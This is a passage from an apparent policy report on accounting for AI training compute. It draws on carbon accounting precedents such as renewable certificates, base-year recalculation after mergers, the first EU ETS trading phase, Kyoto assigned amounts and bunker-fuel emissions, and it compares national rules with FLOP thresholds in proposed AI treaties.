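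The American Council on Renewable Energy, an industry group, replies that steady demand for certificates matters to the US market and that long-term contracts can directly lead to new projects. A January 2025 report for the US Environmental Protection Agency also credited voluntary buyers with new capacity, although its lower estimate was only 7% of what developers had built. Brander (2025), a professor of carbon accounting at Edinburgh, objects that even this rests on a 2011 working paper about a different market, where the law requires power suppliers to buy certificates. Investors can rely on that demand more than on voluntary purchases. Brander also worked on the 115-company study, so he is hardly neutral, but his objection is sound. The evidence supports long-term contracts with new plants much better than it supports certificates bought separately from existing ones.

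Stricter rules on certificates would change many companies' results. Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, recalculated the emissions of 206 companies, accepting only certificates from nearby, fairly new plants under long-term contracts. The companies' combined emissions reduction fell only from 21% to 17%, but the share behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%. A few companies did better because they had already replaced doubtful certificates with ones that met the stricter rules.

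### The hourly-matching proposal

In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed tightening the market-based method. Large companies would have to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, so solar power generated at noon could no longer cover electricity used at midnight. The clean power would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller companies could keep annual matching, and a company without hourly data could use a standard consumption pattern.

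GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary*, first published in July 2026, covers 1,072 responses. Of the 909 respondents who rated hourly matching, 22% supported it and 70% gave it little or no support. Among companies, 12% supported it and 82% opposed it. Academics and non-profit groups were about evenly divided. Among data and software providers, who might sell the necessary tools, 81% supported it, though only 21 of them answered.

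Nearly all supporters wanted to end claims of using solar power at night. Opponents mostly feared that companies would buy less clean energy if the rules became too demanding, or objected to the cost of collecting and auditing the data. The respondents chose to take part, and many had targets that the change would put at risk, so the vote is weak evidence for or against the proposal. Supporters also could not rely fully on the modelling, because it found large benefits when the generators were new, and the proposal didn't require new generators.

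The GHG Protocol's standards board responded in July by asking for more work on several market-based approaches. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that a working group would start looking for a compromise in September. A former executive at the energy company Schneider Electric said that, meanwhile, fewer businesses were signing contracts for wind and solar power, partly because they were waiting for the rules.

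The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, but *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the initiative will require major energy users to disclose their level of hourly matching. Some companies can already do so. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes Google's use of certificates that record the hour of generation.

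### Keeping certificates out of the compute count

A compute ledger could have the same problem if companies could buy certificates to lower the figure they report. Suppose another cloud company, F, uses 3 units a year to serve customers and sells D certificates that those units were not used for training. Under a market-based rule, D could subtract them from its 8 units, report 5 and appear to meet its limit of 7. F would have served its customers anyway, and D would have trained as much as before. Under a system of tradable allowances, D would still report 8 units and would have to hold allowances for all of them.

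Certificates exist partly because electricity from every generator mixes in the grid, and nobody can trace a unit of power to a particular customer. But a data centre's logs can show whose job ran on which chips, so a compute ledger doesn't need averages or certificates to decide who used them. Rental contracts matter only as evidence of who directed the work.

The GHG Protocol now plans to advise companies to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another (GHG Protocol, 2026). In a compute ledger, a developer could likewise report paying for safety research or persuading another company to train less, but neither would reduce its own compute count.

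The dispute over hours matters for compute too. Under the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum for outside customers, a company judged on its annual average could use all its chips for training for 109 days in a row and still comply by serving only outside customers for the rest of the year. To prevent this, a regulator would have to check the share every week or every day, and it would be wise to say so before companies plan around an annual figure.

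## Keeping a baseline comparable after mergers and other changes

The Science Based Targets initiative has approved emissions targets for more than 10,000 companies, according to GHG Protocol. Such a target usually requires a company to cut its emissions by some percentage from an earlier year, called its base year. Compute limits could work the same way. If developer D used 8 units in its base year and had to cut by an eighth, its limit would be 7. But companies buy and sell sites, and sometimes each other, so D may no longer contain the operations that produced the 8 units. (Countries have base years too, 1990 for most of those with Kyoto targets, but they rarely merge.)

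### Which changes count

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* gives three reasons to recalculate the base year, each only if the effect is significant: operations moved from one company to another through a merger, sale or outsourcing; the company adopted a better method or better data; or it found errors. Organic growth and decline, such as raising output or opening and closing plants, do not require recalculation. A purchased plant was already emitting under its former owner, so buying it adds no emissions to the atmosphere, whereas opening a new plant does.

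Suppose D's own site performed 2 units in the base year. D then buys a start-up that performed 0.5 units in the base year, and the two together now perform 3 units.

| Treatment of the base year | Base year | Now | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| D leaves it unchanged | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| D adds the start-up's 0.5 units | 2.5 | 3 | 20% |

The second row is the correct one under the rules. The other 0.5 units of apparent growth came from the purchase.

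When a company sells a unit, it subtracts that unit's base-year emissions from its baseline. *Tracking Emissions Over Time*, from Climate Leaders, a former voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of a company whose three business units together emit 75 tonnes in the base year and later 90. It sells one unit and reports 60 tonnes, which looks like a cut of 15. The sold unit had emitted 25 tonnes in the base year, so the restated baseline is 50 tonnes and the remaining units' emissions have risen by 10.

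If the start-up didn't exist in the base year, D adds nothing to its baseline, restates only the years since the start-up began, and reports growth of 50%. This exception would apply often in AI, where many companies and data centres are only a few years old.

A change of method is sometimes hard to tell from a real change. A factory that switches to a cleaner fuel has really cut its emissions, so it keeps its base year even though its emission factor is new. Likewise, D would keep its base year if it moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training, but would have to recalculate it if the regulator published new weights for the two formats.

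### How large a change must be

Each company currently chooses its own significance threshold, the size of change that triggers a baseline recalculation, and its auditor checks only that the company follows it. The working group revising the *Corporate Standard* wants every company to set a numerical threshold. In August 2026, 24 of 35 members supported a recommended maximum of 5%, with six opposed (GHG Protocol). The Science Based Targets initiative already requires 5%.

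The 5% threshold could apply to the total emissions covered by a target or to each scope separately. WBCSD describes a company whose scope 3 figures change by 5% but whose total changes by only 4%, so it needn't recalculate. The initiative's newest standard applies the threshold to each scope, and most of the working group favours this. A 6% change in the same company's scope 3 figures would cross the scope 3 threshold, even though the total would change by less than 5%.

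The current rules count small changes together, so a company can't avoid recalculating its baseline by buying one small firm after another. But members said they needed clearer instructions on when the running total should trigger a recalculation. One asked whether a purchase and a sale should cancel out. Another pointed out that an error smaller than 5% may still decide whether a company has met its target.

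That last objection is decisive for a cap. Five per cent of D's 8 units is 0.4 units, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is four times the AI Act's threshold. For a larger developer, 5% could exceed a smaller rival's whole account. Emissions accounting uses a percentage threshold because reconstructing old emissions takes a lot of work, particularly in scope 3. If a compute ledger has a dated entry for every run, moving a start-up's entries into D's account takes very little work, so the regulator could require it for every acquisition. The regulator could keep a threshold for minor improvements to old estimates, provided they didn't affect compliance.

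Companies often lack the records they need to recalculate a base year. A member of the group noted in 2025 that small firms bought by larger ones may never have counted their emissions. Under the draft rules, the buyer would use actual activity data if it exists and otherwise estimate, preferably by scaling back figures from a reliable recent year using a measure such as revenue. If it can't do that either, the buyer could choose a later base year or disclose that it hasn't recalculated. GHG Protocol staff called the last option the most controversial.

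Revenue would be a poor guide to a start-up's past computing, since a start-up may train models for two years before it sells anything. Rental invoices and chip purchases would be better. If the buyer has no evidence of that computing, the acquisition should not raise the buyer's baseline under a cap. This would give start-ups that hope to be bought a good reason to keep their logs.

### Fixed and rolling base years

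The 2004 standard also allows a rolling base year, which moves forward every year, so a company compares its emissions only with the previous year's. This makes acquisitions easier because the company needs only one year of the other firm's data, but it also hides long-term growth. A developer whose compute grew by 20% a year would report 20% growth each time, although after five years it would be using about two and a half times as much compute.

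Ten of 14 members voted to drop the rolling base year option in May 2025 (GHG Protocol), and that was still the plan a year later. Few companies seem to use it. A member who was uneasy about fixed years replied that a base year becomes less relevant and harder to recalculate as time passes. That is true, and companies do tend to change base years. GHG Protocol (2025) found that of 1,687 companies that reported a scope 1 base year to CDP in both 2018 and 2023, 81% had changed it. A company may have a good reason, such as starting a new target, but it could also pick a year that makes it look better. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group* (2026) therefore proposes requiring the base year to represent typical operations. Companies could still average several years, which reduces the effect of unusual events such as the drop in emissions during the pandemic.

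AI developers grow too fast to have a typical year. OpenAI's capacity grew more than ninefold in two years, so under a cap, the choice of base year would affect its limit far more than any of the adjustments above. The regulator should therefore choose one base year for all developers.

### A deal in the middle of the year

If D buys the start-up on 1 July, it should recalculate both the base year and the current year under the current guidance, as if it had owned the start-up throughout. D may wait until the following year if it doesn't yet have the data. The working group would keep this recommendation, but also the option of counting only the months after the deal and adjusting fully the next year. GHG Protocol's *CS TWG Subgroup 1 Meeting 12* (2026) records a view that partial-year figures add too little to justify the burden, while one member thought they would be easier to read beside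 financial accounts. In August another member said that, under guidance from the IFRS, the international reporting standards, companies should not restate past emissions after structural changes.

Suppose D's own site performs 2.4 units this year and the start-up 0.6, spread evenly over the months. Counting the start-up for the whole year gives 3 units against a base of 2.5. Counting it only from July gives 2.7 against 2.25, because D adds half of the start-up's figure to both this year's total and the base. Growth is 20% either way. If D counted the start-up from July this year but for the whole of the base year, it would compare 2.7 with 2.5 and report growth of only 8%.

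For compliance, the split by date is better. The start-up chose its own runs until July, so the 0.3 units from before then should count against its limit, and the 0.3 units from after July against D's. Half of the start-up's annual limit would then pass to D for the second half of the year. If the whole limit passed to D instead, D could buy a firm in December that had hardly trained anything and use up that firm's annual limit in a few weeks.

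### When D stops renting

Now suppose that D builds a new site and moves the 6 units it rents from the cloud company C onto its own chips. (Rented computing is scope 2 in the compute version of the scopes.)

| | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| After the move | 8 | 0 | 8 |

D's scope 1 figure quadruples although D trains as much as before. The existing Scope 3 Standard doesn't require a recalculation when work moves between scopes like this. Climate Leaders had the same rule, but only for companies that had been reporting the outsourced work all along. Under Climate Leaders, if D had reported only scope 1 in its base year, it would have to add the 6 rented units to its baseline.

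The working group wants to restate the base year as well, so that D's base year would also show 8 units in scope 1 and none in scope 2. This would make each scope's trend meaningful again. In the August poll, 19 of 36 members supported this as a requirement and 11 as a recommendation, while three opposed it. Members worried that companies might not have old data detailed enough to separate the work that moved. One wanted companies to tell readers that the restated figures are artificial, since D did rent those chips in its base year.

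A cap can avoid most of this by applying to all the training D directs, on owned and rented chips combined. That total stays at 8, so the limit can stay the same. Separate limits for each scope would be a mistake, because D would appear to break one of them when it built a site.

### Mergers, licences and hiring in AI

SpaceX absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. The chips, staff and models moved together, so the emissions rules would be easy to apply. SpaceX would add xAI's base-year training to its own, and any limit on xAI would pass to SpaceX. The choice of base year would matter a good deal, though, because Colossus, xAI's large data centre in Memphis, started up in 2024. With a base year of 2023, all the training there would count as growth.

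SpaceX later bought Cursor, a coding tool that had offered its users models from several developers. Only the training that Cursor directed would move into SpaceX's account. Training for the other developers' models would stay in those developers' accounts, however much Cursor's users relied on those models.

In other deals, one company licenses another's technology and hires some of its staff without buying it. In December 2025, Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology and that Groq's founder, president and other employees would join Nvidia. Groq remained independent and kept its cloud service. The GHG Protocol defines a structural change as a transfer of ownership or control over operations that emit, so such a deal would not change either firm's base year. Leaving the base years unchanged would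 do little harm in a training ledger, because Groq's business is inference.

Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection is more awkward, since Inflection trained its own models. Microsoft hired most of its staff and licensed its models, while Inflection remained a separate company. If both had been under a cap, someone would have had to decide whether part of Inflection's limit should go to Microsoft.

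Letting the limit follow the chips would be easy to check, but it would give limits to the cloud companies that own most of them. It would also encourage firms to keep obsolete chips for the sake of the limit attached. Staff are an even worse basis. They can resign whenever they like, and nobody can say how many FLOP belong to an engineer. A licensed model is a copy, so both companies have it afterwards and there is nothing to divide. (Models whose weights anyone can download are a separate question.)

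The limit should therefore stay with the company that held it until that company merges or registers a transfer, and any increase for the buyer should match a decrease for the seller. In a deal like Inflection's, the smaller firm would keep its limit. If that firm then trained a model that its former staff had designed at their new employer, and handed over the weights, the run would count against the new employer because it chose the run and received the result. If the new employer trains a licensed model further, it should also list that model in the entry for the run, as it would a teacher model.

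If the regulator gives every developer a minimum limit so that newcomers can start, D could still collect several of these minimums by founding or buying small firms. A group should therefore get only one minimum, however many companies it owns.

### What went wrong in the first EU trading phase

All these adjustments assume the original figure was right. The estimates behind the first EU ETS caps came largely from figures that companies supplied in a hurry, knowing that a higher figure could bring them more free allowances. Governments then added growth forecasts, which were often generous.

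The first verified reports appeared in spring 2006. Plants had emitted about 2.0 billion tonnes in 2005 and had received about 2.1 billion allowances. The allowance price, which had reached about €30 in April, fell by more than half within weeks.

Bad baselines may not explain the whole surplus, because a plant can also have allowances left over after cutting its emissions. Emissions over the first two years were about 3% below the allowances, a surplus of roughly 60 million tonnes a year. In 2008, the economists Denny Ellerman and Barbara Buchner estimated that companies had cut between 50 and 100 million tonnes a year in response to the allowance price. Without those cuts, emissions would have been between 10 million tonnes a year below the number of allowances and 40 million above it.

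So real cuts could account for most of the surplus, but only because governments had set the cap almost exactly at the level emissions were heading for anyway. With the cap that close, an error of a few per cent in the baseline was enough to remove the scarcity of allowances. Better baselines would probably have prevented the shock of 2006, though any allowances left over would still have become worthless at the end of 2007, because companies couldn't carry them forward.

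### Whether to verify before setting limits

A compute cap would be more exposed to this problem, because the EU accepts a 30% error in estimates of training compute, ten times the surplus that upset the carbon market. If D overstated its base year by only 15%, reporting 9.2 units instead of 8, a cut of one eighth would leave it with a limit of 8.05. It could then keep using 8 units a year and still comply.

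Limits based on a company's past compute use should therefore wait until someone has verified that use. A past year is a better base year than a future one. A future year would be easy to monitor, but developers would have a reason to train as much as they could during it. Nobody kept official logs for past years, but developers and their suppliers have invoices, chip orders, power bills and job records that they made for other purposes and can't easily change now. Auditors could reconstruct the year's compute use from these records and leave out whatever the developer couldn't document.

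If a government had to act sooner, it could issue provisional limits somewhat below what companies reported and raise them after the audit, since raising a limit is much easier than taking back one that a company has already used. It could also start with the same per-run limit for everyone, which requires no baseline. Auctioning allowances would remove each developer's incentive to exaggerate its history, but the government would still need a reliable total for the whole industry to decide how many to sell.

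## Assigning emissions and compute to countries

Only a government can fine a company or send inspectors into a data centre, so an international cap also needs accounts for countries. In the running example, the developer D and the cloud company C both have their headquarters in country X, but 11 of the 13 units of training (10^26 FLOP each) take place in country Y. Climate treaties assign emissions to the country where they occur, so the emissions of a Japanese-owned car factory in Britain belong in Britain's inventory.

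### How a country compiles its inventory

The IPCC's guidelines tell governments to count emissions on their territory and in offshore areas under their jurisdiction. Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova (2006), in *Reporting Guidance and Tables*, explain how to treat sources that don't fit this rule neatly. Carbon dioxide from road vehicles is assigned to the country that sold the fuel, so if a lorry fills its tank in Luxembourg and drives to Spain, Luxembourg counts it. Filling stations record their sales, but nobody records where the lorry burned the fuel. If a pipeline crosses a border, each country counts the leaks from its own stretch. No country's total includes emissions from bunker fuels, which ships and aircraft use for international journeys.

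A government can't put a meter on every car and cow, so it multiplies activity data by an emission factor. Activity data, according to IPCC's *Glossary* (2019), measure how much of an emitting activity took place in a given period. The emission factor is the amount of gas per unit of that activity. This is how the calculation might look for two sources in a small country:

| Source | Activity data | Emission factor | Emissions (million t CO2e) | Uncertainty |
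|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol cars | 1 million tonnes of petrol | 3.07 t of CO2 per tonne | 3.07 | ±5% |
| Dairy cows | 1 million cows | 120 kg of methane per cow, at a GWP of 28 | 3.36 | ±40% |
| Total | | | 6.43 | ±21% |

The two errors are independent, so the government combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(0.15² + 1.34²) = 1.35 million tonnes, or 21% of the total. Perfect data on petrol would barely reduce this uncertainty, but halving the error for cows would reduce it to 11%.

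This is why governments don't use the best method for everything. IPCC (2006) offers three tiers of method for fuel combustion, and other emission sources have similar tiers. Tier 1 uses the IPCC's default factors, Tier 2 uses country-specific factors, and Tier 3 uses detailed models or data from individual plants. *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (Goodwin, Paciornik and colleagues, 2019) advises governments to concentrate on "key categories", those that strongly affect the total, its trend or its uncertainty. In the simplest test, a government ranks its sources by size and counts down the list until it reaches 95% of the total. It should generally use Tier 2 or 3 for those sources. When a government changes its method for a source, it has to recalculate every year back to the base year, as it does when the GWP values change.

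For sites too small to report their own measurements, a national compute ledger could estimate compute the way greenhouse gas inventories estimate emissions, by multiplying activity data (chip-hours) by a factor (FLOP per chip-hour). It could also use the codes that governments enter in place of a figure. Sanz Sánchez and colleagues list separate codes for "not occurring" and "not estimated", a distinction that matters a great deal under a cap. The code for confidential data is riskier. It lets a government merge a sensitive source into a larger category, which keeps the national total correct but would prevent outsiders from seeing the size of training runs at a military data centre.

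### How Kyoto turned inventories into limits

The Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialised country that joined a budget for 2008–2012, called its assigned amount:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5 years

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and had a target of 92% could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. It could emit more than 92 million in a cold year and make up for it in a mild one without harming the climate. A five-year budget for compute would be much less safe, because if Y had a budget of 11 units a year, it could use all 55 units on one run unless the treaty also limited the size of single runs.

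The base year was 1990 for most countries, but former communist countries could choose an earlier year, before their economies began to shrink. Poland chose 1988, and Hungary the average of 1985 to 1987. Any country could use 1995 for certain industrial gases. Another clause let some countries add emissions from deforestation to their base year. It mainly helped Australia, where land clearing fell soon after 1990, so part of the reduction it could count had happened before the protocol existed.

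The fifteen countries then in the EU each had a target of 92%, but they pooled their targets and divided the total differently. Luxembourg agreed to cut its emissions by 28%, while Portugal could increase its own by 27%. If the group had missed its joint target, each member would have been responsible for its own new target. X and Y could similarly agree to a joint limit of 13 units, and it would then matter little to other countries which of the two counted the training in Y.

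Kyoto's largest accounting problem came from Russia and Ukraine. Their target was 100% of 1990 emissions, but their emissions had fallen when their economies collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia emitted about 3.3 billion tonnes in its base year, which gave it an allowance of 16.6 billion for the five-year period, but it emitted only about 11 billion. Ukraine had around 2.6 billion tonnes left over, so together they had a surplus of roughly 8 billion, about eight times what all the plants in the EU ETS emitted in 2024. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because any country that bought it could emit more without anyone else having cut emissions.

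Better inventories would not have prevented the surplus. The decline in emissions was already clear in 1997, when governments agreed the targets, and they probably gave Russia a generous budget partly to secure its participation. In 2012 governments agreed a partial remedy for the Kyoto Protocol's second period, which lasted eight years. Any part of a country's new budget above eight times its average annual emissions in 2008–2010 would be cancelled. A compute treaty could include such a rule from the start, so that no country received more than it had recently used.

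### What the Paris Agreement changed

The US never joined Kyoto. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* attributes domestic opposition mainly to the lack of limits for large developing countries such as China and India. The Paris Agreement dropped the common formula, and each country now chooses its own target and base year. It also made reporting stricter. Before then, industrialised countries filed inventories every year, while developing countries reported less often and under looser rules. Now nearly all countries must file a biennial transparency report, with an inventory, under one set of rules that allows some flexibility for developing countries that need it. The least developed countries and small island states may decide when to report.

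The first biennial transparency reports were due at the end of 2024. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) covers over 100 submitted by 15 April 2025, from countries that produced about 75% of the world's emissions in 2020. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the COP31 climate summit, counts 140 reports and expert reviews of 112 as of 19 November 2026. Stiell's *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) reports that governments failed to agree on the draft, but the draft's count is close to the 138 in Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, published a month earlier.

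That is a good result for a system with almost no penalties. In July 2026, 14 countries still hadn't filed everything required, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The committee sends letters and offers help, and calls itself non-punitive. Other governments don't apply much pressure either. At a session in June, 37 countries, including China, presented their reports, but only 25 countries submitted questions, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). The Center for Global Sustainability considers the low interest in this public stage the main shortfall of the first round.

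A compute cap would need more up-to-date accounts than these. The first reports under the Paris Agreement, due in 2024, contained data only up to 2022. With the same delay, a report on a fast-growing developer such as OpenAI would describe the company when it was far smaller. A country that filed eighteen months late could have trained several generations of models in the meantime.

A large country can stop reporting its emissions, as the US has done. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) gives 27 January 2026 as the date the US left the Paris Agreement. A month later the US gave notice that it would also leave the 1992 climate treaty, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates that exit to 27 February 2027. Until then the US must still submit a yearly inventory. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* notes that it failed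 to submit the one due in 2025. UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2026* (2026) gives a filing date for every party listed except the US, whose entry is blank. The US is also missing from UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026), which lists the countries whose next reports are due at the end of December.

Outsiders can fill part of the gap. Robbie Andrew, a researcher at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told Carbon Brief that other groups could "get pretty close" to the official figures for carbon dioxide, because the US still publishes detailed energy data. Emissions of other gases and emissions from land use are far harder to estimate, and nothing guarantees that the US will keep publishing the energy data. If the US left a compute treaty, outsiders could estimate its computing capacity, but not how much of it went into training.

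### Three ways to divide thirteen units

Three rules for assigning compute to countries each have something in their favour. A territorial rule counts training where the chips are. A headquarters rule counts it in the home country of the company that directs the training. A user rule counts it in the countries where people use the finished models. For the user rule, suppose that half of the users live in X, a tenth in Y and the rest elsewhere:

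| Rule | X | Y | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 2 | 11 | 0 | 13 |
| Headquarters | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Users | 6.5 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 13 |
| X by headquarters, Y by territory | 13 | 11 | 0 | 24 |
| X by territory, Y by headquarters | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each rule gives the correct total if both countries use it. If they use different rules, the total can be almost twice the physical 13 units or less than a sixth of it. Governments that could choose their rule would want high figures when the treaty set their limits and low ones when they reported. Suppose X and Y claimed base-year figures of 13 and 11 units and agreed to cut them by 10%. Their limits would add up to 21.6 units. If they then switched rules and reported a total of 2 units, they would have a surplus of 19.6 units, more than all the training in both countries, without having reduced their compute.

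The territorial rule assigns compute to the country that can inspect it. Officials in Y can enter a data centre there, read its meters and cut off its electricity, even if the developer comes from a country outside the treaty. But Y has little influence over D's plans. If Y enforced its limit strictly, D could rent chips in a third country, and the compute recorded for Y would fall while D trained as much as before.

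X has that influence because it can demand D's records from every country where D trains, fine the company and prosecute its managers. Counting by headquarters also fits a cap that makes the company choosing the training runs liable. Outsiders can also trace who owns chips more easily than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only 15%. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of counting by headquarters, since Epoch looked only for large sites and many owners rent their chips to others.

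The weakness of this rule is that a company can move its headquarters. If D moved its headquarters to Y, and C directed the training at the joint venture, X's total would fall from 13 units to 5 and Y's would rise from zero to 8, even though no chips had moved. D's share of the national limit would have to move with it. Setting up a shell company in Y shouldn't count as a move, so the treaty would need to define a group's headquarters as the place where the people who control it work.

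Assigning a model's training compute to the countries where its users live has a moral appeal, because the people who benefit from the model would share responsibility for its training. The closest equivalent in climate policy is counting the emissions embodied in imports, which no climate treaty uses for its limits. The method is hardly workable for compute, because nobody knows at the start of training who will use the model. Each country's share would change every year, and nobody could calculate the shares for a model that anyone can download. The rule might still help governments decide how to split the cost of inspections.

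Headquarters is probably the best basis for a national limit, with territory as a fallback. X would count all 13 units. If a developer from a country outside the treaty rented another unit in Y, Y would count that one. Y would also have to report the other 11 units and let inspectors in, although they didn't count against its limit. Each ledger entry would need to record both the location of the chips and the developer's home country, so that anyone could calculate the totals under either rule and check that they agreed.

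This solution creates a political problem. If limits were based on past use, the few countries with large AI developers would hold nearly all the rights to train models, and Y, which hosts most of the chips, would have none. Y could reasonably demand something in return, such as access to the models or a share of the limit for any developers of its own.

### Duties and thresholds in treaty proposals

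Treaty proposals have mostly avoided this argument by limiting single training runs and clusters of chips instead of national totals. The strictest thresholds come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can do it safely. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why MIRI chose them. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance, and an international body could monitor and pause them. The draft would also ban post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using existing models of any size.

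These limits are very low. A training run at the ban threshold would cost about a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took four times as much compute. MIRI argues that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, so it is safer to stop early. A regulator can measure compute before a run, but a model's abilities become clear only afterwards. Algorithms also improve, and MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if the treaty took two years to come into force, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

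Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals, including MIRI's. Four leave the threshold open. The others that set one, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*:

| Proposal | Ban on runs above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban on clusters faster than (FLOP/s) |
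|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 | 10^22 | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

D's largest run, at 6 × 10^26 FLOP, would be illegal under the first two proposals and need a licence under the other two. The limits on speed also depend on the number format. A cluster of 10^19 FLOP/s would be about 10,000 H100s if the treaty referred to 16-bit operations and about 5,000 if it referred to 8-bit ones.

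These proposals assign most duties by territory. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations, but only two would license developers or users. MIRI's draft would have countries gather their chips into monitored facilities. It is also the only one that would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement, which would stop their developers from renting chips in a member country.

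With a limit on each run, X and Y don't have to decide whose total the run belongs to. Both can have a duty to stop an illegal run, X by refusing D a licence and Y by refusing to host the work, so the run goes ahead only if both governments fail. The treaty should still name one country that has to act first, or each may wait for the other.

Low thresholds put a heavy burden on the host government. MIRI would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. It calculates that such a cluster, running at its full rated 16-bit speed, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit for a single run. At 40% of that speed, it would need five years. MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is hiding them, but that detection quickly gets harder below this size.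 Yet 10,000 H100s at 40% of their 16-bit speed could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, 120 times MIRI's limit. To find smaller sites, other countries would depend largely on the host government, which can search buildings and demand records from chip dealers and power companies.

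## Handling activity that has no national home

A cargo ship can be owned in one country, registered in a second, managed from a third and crewed through an agency in a fourth. It burns much of its fuel on the high seas, outside any country's territory. Climate negotiators have argued since the 1990s over which country should count these emissions, and no national total includes them yet. An AI training run can be just as hard to assign to a country if it uses chips in several countries or a data centre in orbit.

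### Why national totals leave out ships and aircraft

In 1995, the first conference of the climate treaty's members asked the UN's aviation body (ICAO) and shipping body (IMO) to help decide who should count emissions from bunker fuels. The following year, UNFCCC (1996) set out eight options, including these five:

| Who would count the emissions | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The country that sells the fuel | Sales data already exist | Ships and aircraft can fill up elsewhere to avoid a tax |
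| The carrier's home country | It can regulate its own companies | Carriers merge, lease and change flags |
| The countries of departure and arrival | The count follows the traffic | Nobody had a method for calculating it |
| The countries where passengers or cargo start and end their journeys | The count is closer to who benefits | Nobody collected the data |
| All countries, in proportion to their other emissions | It covers everything and needs little data | It ignores who flies or ships goods |

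The other three options were to assign emissions by the nationality of the passenger or cargo owner, to count only emissions in a country's own airspace or waters, and to assign emissions to nobody. A treaty committee soon narrowed the list to the first four options in the table and assigning emissions to nobody.

Each rule would have moved large amounts of emissions between countries. The fuel that ships took on in the Netherlands in 1992 produced about 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to a fifth of all Dutch emissions in 1990, as listed in EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025), from the European Commission's emissions database. Greece, by contrast, would have preferred a rule based on fuel sales, because its companies owned 14.8% of the world's cargo tonnage but it sold only 2.9% of the fuel oil.

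Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol requires industrialised countries to pursue limits on these emissions through ICAO and the IMO. The EU wanted the text to mention a tax on aviation fuel, but negotiators deleted the reference. Governments asked the committee to keep working on who should count the emissions.

The EU hoped to settle that question by 2005, but its members disagreed. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* describes a December 2002 survey in which the European Commission's first choice was to allocate aircraft emissions by fuel sales and ship emissions by route. Spain preferred to allocate by the airline's nationality, Austria wanted to assign emissions to companies instead of countries, and three other governments couldn't rank the options yet.

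The Australian government (1999) called separate reporting "a sufficient interim approach", and it is still the rule. UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport* explains that countries calculate their bunker emissions, leave them out of the national total and list them on a separate line. ICAO and the IMO sent the committee another round of reports in June 2026.

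Meanwhile the emissions have more than doubled:

| | 1990 (million t CO2) | 2024 (million t CO2) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| International aviation | 261 | 614 | 136% |
| International shipping | 371 | 698 | 88% |
| World total | 22,660 | 39,633 | 75% |

Together, the two sectors now emit 1.3 billion tonnes a year, more than Japan. The lack of national limits can't explain all of this growth, because travel and trade grew quickly and aircraft still have no cheap substitute for kerosene. But no government missed a target because of the growth. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 1% fall in emissions from both sectors this year, partly because of reduced air traffic in the Middle East. Climate TRACE (2026), which tracks emissions independently, links a fall in shipping emissions to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which, like the reduced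 air traffic, has little to do with climate policy.

### CORSIA and the Net-Zero Framework

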